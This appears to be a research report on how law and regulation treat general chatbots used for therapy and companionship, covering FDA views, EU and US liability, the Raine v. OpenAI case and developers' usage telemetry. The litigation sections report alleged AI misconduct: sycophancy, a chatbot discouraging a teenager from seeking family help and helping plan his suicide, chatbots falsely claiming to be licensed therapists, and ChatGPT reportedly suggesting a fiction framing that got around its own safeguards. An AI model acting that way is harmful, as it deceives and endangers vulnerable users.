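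The FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depressive disorder who were not in therapy. The example patient had repeatedly refused therapy but was willing to try software, so the scenario was close to using a chatbot in place of therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that members saw benefits in earlier and wider access to treatment. They wanted a clinician to examine each patient before prescribing, and doubted that a trial comparing the chatbot with a waiting list would be good enough. They also wanted monitoring after release to guard against the product's function drifting from its intended use.

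The committee was more worried about versions sold without a prescription. It would consider one for people already diagnosed only if their depression was mild. It saw much greater risk in a chatbot that diagnosed and treated depression by itself, and the greatest risk in one that diagnosed and treated several conditions in people who simply felt sad. This last version is closest to what a general chatbot already does when someone describes their symptoms and asks for help, although no company has labelled a general chatbot for that purpose.

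Several public speakers objected to the narrow scope. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin said that people widely use general models for mental health support and that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as devices. But Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that existing policy handled the main risks of such products.

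### FDA action since the meeting

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, published on 18 August 2026, proposes judging risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the scale for what the software does, which runs from giving no direction, through directing or taking action, to full autonomy. The agency is also considering tests modelled on how human clinicians qualify, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

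Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies a threshold issue that the FDA's paper leaves open, which is which chatbots count as devices. The FDA's paper does distinguish the finished product from the underlying model. The company that makes a device would have to evaluate the whole product, while the model's developer could voluntarily file information about the model with the FDA. A start-up selling a depression chatbot would therefore be responsible for meeting the device requirements, even if a larger company had trained the model.

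The discussion paper has no legal force. The FDA web page that introduces it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The public had until 19 October to respond, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. The FDA had not yet written its policy in early November, when Reuter (2026) covered the responses in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. Covington points out that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and took years to follow it with key guidance.

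### Europe and Britain

Article 2(12) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials or statements, and in its clinical evaluation. Like the AI Act's definition, it leaves out known use and has no equivalent of the American phrase "design or composition". The Regulation's recitals add that general-purpose software is not a device, even when people use it in healthcare, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

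In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a system for recording the brain's electrical activity was a medical device. A competitor argued that this function made it one, while BioSemi, which sold the system, said it did not intend it for medical use. The Court held, under the directive that preceded the Regulation, that such a product is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends a medical purpose. A chatbot provider could likewise argue that it intends no medical purpose, as long as its advertising is consistent with that claim.

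A chatbot that qualifies as a device is at least class IIa under the Regulation if it supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. An outside body must assess devices of that class, and this requirement can make the chatbot high-risk under the AI Act.

In 2023 Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a language model intended only for general purposes is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. A model that a developer adapts or directs towards a medical purpose probably is one. The MHRA's 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology considers what a product does as well as its purpose, so a digital leaflet about depression is unlikely to be a device, but a chatbot sold to treat depression probably would be.

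### Whether device-like answers should be enough

Some researchers think regulators should look at what a model produces, regardless of its disclaimer. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 clinical scenarios and compared the answers with the FDA's criteria for when software that supports medical decisions is a device. Both models readily gave device-like advice in emergencies, although they had been prompted to stay within the limits for non-device software. The researchers concluded that such models need regulation if hospitals or clinics formally adopt them.

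The study is good evidence that instructions alone do not keep a model within a legal category. It is weaker evidence about therapy, because the correct response to a long conversation about grief is less clear than the correct response to an emergency. The study measured only the models' answers, so it cannot show what the developers intended or how often real users ask such questions.

Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the FDA's committee that the line between wellness tools and mental health devices is flawed, because the two overlap and a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. An intended use fixed at release cannot account for that change. She also doubted that people who avoid therapy would heed warnings.

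The opposing argument is that a test based on output or actual use would cover every general tool, including search engines, where people look up their symptoms, and forums, where they discuss their medication. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that "device" should not cover tools outside the statutory definition. The evidence would also be hard to produce. Each digital mental health device that the FDA has authorised is for a specific condition and has evidence for that condition. A general chatbot will discuss any condition, so its provider could not realistically run a trial for each one, let alone repeat the trials whenever it updated the model.

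A regulator could review only the therapy function of an app if that function is a separate module, such as one for depression. This works less well when one model writes every reply, including coding help, because there is no separate part to test or switch off. The provider could train the model to refuse, but a refusal broad enough to exclude all therapy would also exclude people who only want to talk about a bad day.

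The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the intent test. If the test is meant to hold companies to their claims, device law should not cover a provider that makes no medical claims. But claims are a poor guide to general chatbots if the test is meant to identify products that patients will rely on as treatment. The American rule allows a position between the two, in which heavy known use counts for more when the developer has also designed for it. The FDA would need to apply that position carefully, because treating a feature that detects suicidal messages as proof of medical intent would give developers a reason to leave the feature out.

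A company's written statements are evidence of intent, but it is unclear whether its chatbot's replies count as such statements when the chatbot falsely claims to be a licensed therapist. They probably should if the company wrote a therapist persona into the product, but the case for counting them is much weaker if a user asked the chatbot to play a therapist.

### State laws on AI therapy

Some American states have restricted AI therapy without relying on device law. Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) cites Illinois as an example of growing state attention to the subject. Nevada and Utah also passed laws in 2025, and the three states' laws treat general chatbots differently.

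| Law | What it does | Position of a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | Unclear if the provider makes no claim to offer therapy |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Bars claims that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, and systems specifically programmed to provide it | Mostly outside, if the provider makes no such claims |
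| Utah, HB 452 | Requires "mental health chatbots" to disclose that they are AI, and limits their advertising and use of data | Covered if it converses much as a therapist would and a reasonable person would believe it can help treat or manage a mental health condition |

The Illinois law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. A general chatbot that takes a depressed user through a set of exercises could meet that definition, and the ban on "providing" therapy applies whether or not the company advertises it. But the law exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. A provider would say that its chatbot is self-help material, but the state could reply that a program that responds to one person's account of their own symptoms is more like a service than a book. Fines can reach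 $10,000 per violation, which could be expensive for a company with many users in the state.

Utah's definition is the closest of the three to a test of foreseeable use. It can cover a chatbot whose provider has never mentioned therapy, because it also depends on what a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can do. Surveys of what users expect from a general chatbot would be relevant evidence under that test, as would the provider's disclaimers if people read and believed them.

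## Foreseeable use and misuse in liability law

Under American product liability law, a company can be liable for harm from a use it never intended, including misuse, if it should have foreseen that use. A company's stated purpose for its product therefore protects it less in a lawsuit than under the AI Act or device law. The rules vary by state, and California's matter most for chatbots because dozens of people have sued OpenAI there. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it.

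### From duty of care to the misuse defence

In a hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old uses a chatbot for homework, starts confiding in it, and harms herself after it has agreed with her bleakest thoughts for weeks. Her parents could sue for both negligence and strict product liability, and foreseeability matters in both claims. For negligence, they would have to prove that the company was careless. Strict product liability requires a defective product but no carelessness.

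In a negligence claim, the judge first decides whether the company owed the girl a duty of care. California judges treat foreseeability as a main factor in that decision, but they assess it in general terms. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a lorry driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a motorist died after hitting the lorry. The state's Supreme Court asked whether stopping there creates a risk of collisions in general, not whether the driver could have predicted this one. For a chatbot, the equivalent question might be whether a design that makes it agree with distressed users is likely to hurt some of them.

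Suicide makes duty harder to establish. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the same court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a professional, and that foreseeing the harm was not enough to create one. A chatbot provider could cite that case, but the parents would answer that the pastors had only failed to act, whereas the company designed and sold the chatbot that talked to their daughter.

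The parents must then show a defect. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, which courts often follow but need not. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and the product is not reasonably safe without it. California lets claimants choose between two tests:

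- Under the consumer-expectations test, they show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.
- Under the risk-benefit test, they show that the design contributed to the harm. The maker must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks.

*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limits the consumer expectations test to products that people can judge from everyday experience. A provider could argue that nobody has settled expectations of a language model, although most parents probably expect a homework helper not to encourage self-harm.

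A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. In California, strict liability for failure to warn covers risks that the maker knew about or could have known about given the scientific knowledge of the time. The danger must arise during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use or misuse, and must be one that ordinary consumers would not have recognised.

Under California's standard jury instruction, CACI No. 1245, misuse is a defence that the maker must prove. The maker must show that someone misused the product after it left the maker's possession, and that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. The instruction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the model runs on the provider's own servers and never leaves the provider's possession.

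Even when a misuse was foreseeable, the claimant can recover less because of it, since California juries may reduce damages in proportion to the injured person's own fault, even in strict liability. The *Restatement*'s commentary does not require makers to guard against every conceivable way of abusing a product. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI developers from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but expressly lets them argue about foreseeability and causation.

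### What a company should have known

Courts treat a company as knowing what a reasonable company would have found out, regardless of what it says it foresaw. This is called constructive knowledge. The *Restatement* makes sellers responsible for reasonable testing before sale and treats them as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, who would keep up with the research.

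Never studying users' conversations with its model protects a provider less in a product liability claim than under the FDA's rule on intended use, because the court can ask what a study would have found.

What a company should know about its users in general differs from what it should know about any one of them. A woman sued OpenAI in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. This is a serious answer to the charge that OpenAI should have stopped this particular man, but a weaker one to a claim about design, because a company that cannot identify the one dangerous conversation may still know that some of its hundreds of millions of users will have one.

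Automated monitoring makes it harder to establish what a company knew. The law usually attributes to a company what its employees learn at work, but a classifier is not an employee, and it may flag a message that no person reads. Claimants can partly avoid this problem by relying on constructive knowledge (what the company should have known), because a reasonable company might have read the messages its classifier flagged.

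### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, pleads defective design and failure to warn, each in strict liability and negligence, along with unfair competition and wrongful death. It alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, that within months the chatbot had become his "confidant and therapist", and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. The complaint blames deliberate design choices, including lasting memory, a human-like manner, sycophancy and constant availability, and calls the death their "predictable result".

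OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Its answer to the lawsuit, quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Says Boy’s Death Was His Own Fault for Using ChatGPT Wrong*, attributes any harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Defendants usually plead every defence they might need, so the list may not reflect a considered theory of the case. Of the five, only unforeseeable use could clear OpenAI completely under California's misuse rule.

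OpenAI also relies on its terms of use, arguing that Adam was under age and that the terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it also pointed to a clause in which users agree not to rely on output as their only source of truth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers say the model directed Adam to help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards.

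OpenAI's terms of use are poor evidence that the use was unforeseeable, because a company that forbids a use has at least thought of it. OpenAI could fairly reply that terms of use also list remote possibilities, and that a ban is a precaution. But a ban that the company does not enforce protects few people, and teenagers predictably ignore age limits. California law also generally lets minors void their contracts.

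The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Insurance Journal, 2025). He was referring to OpenAI's written instructions for its models. The Raines allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that on 8 May 2024 OpenAI told it to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to end the conversation. They say OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content on 12 February 2025.

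If those instructions read as alleged, OpenAI expected users to talk to ChatGPT about suicide, because it wrote a rule for those conversations. That would make it very hard to argue that such use was unforeseeable in general, but it would not show that OpenAI expected the model to help anyone plan a death. The Raines acknowledge in their complaint that OpenAI also instructed the model not to encourage or enable self-harm. They attribute the change to a desire for engagement. OpenAI could instead say it made the change because a flat refusal may leave someone in crisis feeling rejected.

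The Raines can also offer the old refusal rule, which OpenAI had already used, as the alternative design that the *Restatement* calls for. They would still have to show that it was safer.

OpenAI's best argument against foreseeability is probably to describe the use more narrowly. A lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot is plainly foreseeable, but a teenager who invents cover stories to defeat its safeguards is less so. This may not be enough, because by 2024 it was common knowledge that people could get around a chatbot's rules by presenting a request as fiction. The New York Times reported in August 2025 that ChatGPT had given Adam the idea by offering information for "writing or world-building". If the transcripts confirm this, the evasion was partly a result of ChatGPT's design.

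### The evidence that could decide it

Most of the evidence is in OpenAI's hands, and some kinds bear on foreseeability much more than others.

| Evidence | Would help OpenAI if it showed | Would help the Raines if it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts | Adam hid his intentions nearly every time | He stated them plainly and the chatbot carried on |
| Automated flags | Few strong signals, or only very late ones | Strong signals over months, with no response |
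| Papers on the changed instructions | Clinical advice in favour of them | Staff warnings, or a wish for longer sessions |
| Tests before release | Realistic long conversations that went safely | No such tests, or failures that OpenAI accepted |
| Earlier complaints and usage records | Little sign of young people in distress | Many similar conversations before Adam's |

The transcripts matter more for causation and for Adam's share of the fault than for what OpenAI should have foreseen. OpenAI has given the court full copies under seal and says the family quoted selectively, so outsiders cannot yet judge either account. OpenAI says Adam had shown risk factors for self-harm long before he used ChatGPT. A jury could find his use entirely foreseeable and still reject the family's claim on that ground.

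OpenAI's self-harm flags are better evidence of its knowledge. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. According to the original complaint, only 23 of those scored above 90% confidence, so how many messages should have alarmed a careful company depends on the confidence threshold. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes the flags as more than 200 mentions of suicide. This discrepancy is a reason to consult the records themselves.

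Foreseeability also depends on the date at which a court judges it. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in May 2024. The first American wrongful-death suit over a companion chatbot followed in October 2024, after Adam had started using ChatGPT but six months before he died. OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT after that suit, so if a court judges foreseeability at the last change before his death rather than at launch, the suit counts as notice. OpenAI could respond that the suit concerned a different kind of product. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* notes that the companion chatbot's maker marketed it as entertainment, while OpenAI markets ChatGPT as general-purpose.

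In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. An internal document that made the same point a year earlier would be much stronger evidence of foreseeability, because the public admission came after Adam's death.

Courts can order companies to produce such records quickly. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge gave OpenAI about a week to give a woman the chat logs of a man she said was stalking her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

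### Where the litigation stands

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge treated the app as a product for claims about specific design features, and was not prepared to hold that the app's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. In July 2025 the judge refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal.

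A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true, so the *Garcia* ruling contains no finding about what Character Technologies should have foreseen. No jury will make one either, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. The ruling also has limited value for *Raine*, because Character.AI sold companionship, which made the defence of unforeseeable use weaker than it is for a general chatbot.

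In California, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026), which also paused the cases until a new judge took over. In their petition, lawyers for some of the other plaintiffs had argued that human-like design leads users to treat a chatbot as a therapist, and called such design "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users".

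Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the ChatGPT product liability cases, and in August he approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. Negligence law would still apply, so what OpenAI should have foreseen would still matter.

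A newer case shows how the unforeseeability defence weakens over time. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with him in March and April 2026. Whatever OpenAI could have foreseen when it launched GPT-4o, it had been defending *Raine* for months by the time of these conversations.

A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg declined in April to dismiss or pause the case in favour of the state proceedings. His ruling, like the coordination order, is procedural and does not decide foreseeability.

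The state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI deceptively called harmful products safe. California's attorney general sued in November, alleging deceptive safety claims and a public nuisance, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

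A deception claim mostly doesn't depend on whether users misused the model, because it concerns whether the company's public statements were true. Records of conversations with distressed users would still be relevant because they could show that OpenAI had reason to doubt its own assurances, even if the terms of use prohibited those conversations.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including software used over the internet, so European courts will largely avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. People can claim compensation under it for medically recognised damage to psychological health.

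Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including "reasonably foreseeable use", the product's presentation and the needs of its intended users. The old 1985 directive already referred to the use one could reasonably expect.

Under Recital 31, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the foreseeable behaviour of groups such as children. On this wording, a predictable misuse might still fall outside the test because it was unreasonable. California's instruction has no such limit, although a jury there can reduce the damages. A European court hearing a case like *Raine* might therefore focus less on whether OpenAI could have predicted a disguised request and more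 on whether it was unreasonable for a suicidal 16-year-old to make one. The recital's reference to children would help the family argue that it was not.

Terms of use would protect a provider less in Europe. The recital states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and Article 15 stops a company from excluding its liability by contract. A court may still reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

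The Directive also makes it risky to withhold records. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence, and if the provider fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A provider can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may remove this defence in some cases. The test is objective, so a provider cannot rely on the defence just because it never looked for the defect.

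The old rules continue to govern products that were on the market before December 2026, including ChatGPT and its rivals. However, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, and the Directive recognises that a software update can be a substantial modification. Replacing the model behind a chatbot seems likely to qualify.

### Defining a product by its capabilities, or listing its uses

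A legislature can avoid much of this argument by regulating chatbots according to what they can do. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". This definition doesn't require proof that the operator intended companionship, or even that many people use the chatbot for it. A general chatbot with a friendly manner and a memory of past conversations would probably qualify.

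Operators must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. They must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

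Evidence of use still matters for parts of SB 243. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so an operator might have to prove that its bot is used only for those purposes. The extra duties toward minors depend on what the operator knows, not on what it should know, so it has little reason to find out which users are children. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will make it harder for them to claim that they did not expect users in crisis.

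Definitions based on capability have the drawback of treating products with very different users alike. An AI tutor that remembers its pupils and encourages them may need the same suicide protocol as an app that sells romance. That may be acceptable for a protocol, since pupils confide in tutors too, but it would be harder to justify imposing expensive duties, such as clinical trials, on both products.

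Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers of high-risk systems to give deployers a general statement of each system's reasonably foreseeable uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses. The developer's duty of care was narrower, covering discrimination arising from a system's intended and contracted uses. Legislators postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate a replacement, so a developer should check the text in force before relying on this wording.

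The 2024 Act would not have required a list for most companionship uses, because a system was high-risk only if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing or health care. Even so, a compulsory list could greatly affect liability. A developer could hardly tell a jury that a use on its own list was unforeseeable, and leaving out a use that competitors had listed would look careless. A developer's lawyers might respond by listing every use they could imagine. This would protect the company from accusations that it left one out, but deployers would learn almost nothing about what people are likely to do.

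## What developers' usage logs show

Developers' logs show that people use general chatbots for companionship and for help with their mental health. These uses make up a small share of conversations but involve a very large number of people. The logs, also called usage telemetry, are a developer's records of how people use its product, usually conversations that an automated classifier has sorted. Telemetry is the best available evidence of what people type into a chatbot, but much weaker evidence of why they type it, how old they are, or what they would have done without the chatbot.

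Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide what to count. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

### From a conversation to a percentage

One of the best-documented telemetry systems is Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it uses Claude to summarise conversations in bulk, so that staff need not read them. Suppose a man writes to Claude one night because he has been lonely since his divorce. His conversation would go through roughly these steps:

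1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations from a chosen period, which may or may not include his.
2. It removes the accounts and conversations that the study does not cover.
3. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what its topic is, and leaves out names and other private details. The answer for his might be "coping with loneliness after a divorce".
4. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then forms clusters by repeatedly assigning each answer to the nearest cluster centre and recalculating the centres.
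5. Clio discards any cluster that contains too few accounts or too few conversations.
6. A model gives each remaining cluster a title and a summary, and a final check removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such systems, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations.

The exclusions in the second step matter a great deal for evidence of companionship use. Tamkin and colleagues' published results leave out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, the interface that other companies use to build on the model. Anthropic's 2025 study of affective conversations likewise covered only Free and Pro accounts on Claude's website. If a start-up sold a companion app that ran on Claude, neither study would include its customers' conversations. The minimum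 cluster size also hides rare uses. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding rare behaviours, even very consequential ones.

Anthropic's staff can see more than the public can. For safety investigations, the company drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, includes some API traffic, and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results. The company may therefore know about a use that does not appear in a published study.

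Analyzing usage logs is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analyzing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. A court deciding what a reasonable company would have found out could fairly consider that cost.

### How clustering can reveal a use nobody listed

Many telemetry systems start from a fixed list of categories. OpenAI publishes the instructions for its topic classifier, which assigns each ChatGPT message to one of 24 categories. The list has no category for companionship, but examples in the instructions show which categories cover companionship messages.

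| Example message | Category |
|---|---|
| "I want you to be my AI girlfriend." | Games and role play |
| "I had an awesome day today; how was yours?" | Greetings and chitchat |
| "Im feeling worried." | Relationships and personal reflection |
| "Give me tips for reducing stress." | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care |

Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening for company could send four messages in one conversation that OpenAI would count under four different categories.

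A fixed list also works poorly for new uses. Suppose people started asking chatbots to imitate their dead relatives. OpenAI's classifier would probably label the requests as role play, and analysts would see at most an unexplained increase in that category. Clio's summaries of these conversations would resemble one another, so k-means could group them in their own cluster, which a model would then title. Nobody would need to have thought of the use in advance. The clusters Clio found in Claude's traffic included interpreting dreams and running fantasy games as a Dungeon Master.

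In October 2024, after releasing a version of Claude that could operate a computer, Anthropic used Clio to cluster conversations involving computer use and look for anything unexpected. It did this because staff had tested the model before release but accepted that they could not anticipate every risk.

Clustering still depends on human choices, because someone has to write the question that the model answers about each conversation. If the question is what task the user wants done, the divorced man's conversation might be labelled "advice on sleeping better", because he asked for that before he started talking about his wife. Anthropic found that a poorly phrased question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. K-means can also group unusual topics badly. Tamkin and colleagues treat the clusters as leads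 to check before acting on them.

A fixed list is better for measuring a known use, because the researcher decides what counts before seeing the result. Anthropic used both methods in its 2025 study of affective conversations. It sorted conversations into six fixed categories, including companionship and counselling, and then clustered the topics within them.

Anthropic also used clustering to look for gaps in the list. In a separate sample of 116,015 conversations, it asked Claude which were emotionally significant to the user. The six categories covered 86% of those. The rest often concerned medical information, dreams or the analysis of poetry, which Anthropic had left out because it regarded them as requests for information. That seems right for a study of companionship but more doubtful for one of therapy substitution, because someone who asks whether they can stop taking an antidepressant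 is also requesting medical information.

### How accurate the labels are

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake, so researchers describe its accuracy with two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases it correctly leaves out.

To validate its 2025 study, Anthropic had three people practise on 11 conversations, settle their disagreements, and then label 100 conversations independently. Claude's labels matched theirs 84.3% of the time on the type of affective conversation and 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was content creation, such as writing a blog post. The users had chosen to share these conversations, for example by submitting feedback, and may not be typical.

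An agreement rate also combines sensitivity and specificity into one number. If the 100 conversations had been a random sample of Claude's traffic, only about three would have been affective. A classifier that missed all three could still have agreed with the raters 97% of the time.

The classifier also included some conversations it should have left out. Anthropic had instructed it to exclude paperwork such as case summaries from the counselling category, but the company found conversations there in which people used Claude to write clinical documents and draft assessment materials.

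The researchers measured Clio's overall accuracy at 94% on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they had set in advance, compared with 5% for random guessing. The result shows that the pipeline works, but synthetic chats are usually tidier than real ones. The test also checked only whether Clio put each chat under the right broad heading, which is probably easier than distinguishing companionship from advice.

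Researchers who cannot read private conversations often test their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. OpenAI did so for its 2025 study of ChatGPT. Anthropic had outside researchers do the same in a 2026 pilot project, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's bias towards casual and creative use. The problem may be smaller for OpenAI, because the WildChat conversations were with ChatGPT's models, but people who donate chats to a public dataset are unlikely to confide in the same way as people who think no one else will read their chats.

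Comparing two methods on the same traffic can expose mistakes that neither would reveal by itself. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with Claude's rating of how concerning each conversation was. The two broadly agreed across clusters, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes, and often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. A company that relied on the flags alone would probably have underestimated the concerning roleplay and overestimated the harm in conversations about Dungeons & Dragons.

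### How common companionship and emotional support are

Besides the 2025 study, the main figures for Claude come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Those for ChatGPT come from a large study of consumer use, which OpenAI summarises in *How people are using ChatGPT*, and from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Each figure is a prevalence, meaning the share of messages, conversations or users that show a given use in a stated period, but the units and definitions differ.

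| Chatbot and period | Sample | Unit | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 6–18 April 2025 | 4,459,238 conversations | Conversation | Personal exchanges motivated by emotional or psychological needs | 2.9% |
| Claude, 6–18 April 2025 | The same | Conversation | Companionship and roleplay combined | Under 0.5% |
| Claude, March–April 2026 | 1 million conversations, about 639,000 after filtering for unique users | Conversation | Asking what to do in one's personal life | About 6% |
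| ChatGPT, up to mid-2025 | 1.5 million conversations | Message | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT, published October 2025 | Users active in a given week | User | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT, published October 2025 | Users active in a given week | User | Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |

Most of the 2.9% was interpersonal advice and coaching. Romantic and sexual roleplay made up less than 0.1% of all conversations, which Anthropic attributes to training Claude to discourage it. The low figure therefore reflects how the company built the product as well as what people want. It is weak evidence of how people would use another company's app if that app ran on the same model and encouraged romance.

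The 6% is an even poorer measure of companionship. Anthropic classified 27% of the guidance conversations as health and wellness, 26% as careers, 12% as relationships and 11% as personal finance. Relationship questions were therefore only about 0.7% of the filtered sample. The study also counted only people who asked what they should do, so it would have excluded a man who only wanted to talk about his divorce.

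In its 2025 study, OpenAI classified single messages, with up to ten earlier messages as context, partly because many people keep one endless conversation that jumps between topics. The researchers used the 24 categories described above, so the 1.9% leaves out users who ask for an AI girlfriend. They also sorted messages by what the user was trying to do, and classified 11% as "expressing", meaning that the user neither asked for information nor wanted a task done. That share is almost six times as large, but it doesn't measure companionship either, because a message that only says "thanks" seems to fit the definition as well as a confession does.

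The October 2025 figures concern people who may be in trouble. OpenAI counted someone as emotionally reliant if they showed possible signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. A widower who chats with it every evening and still sees his friends would not count. The share of users who turn to ChatGPT for company is therefore probably much higher than the reported 0.15%.

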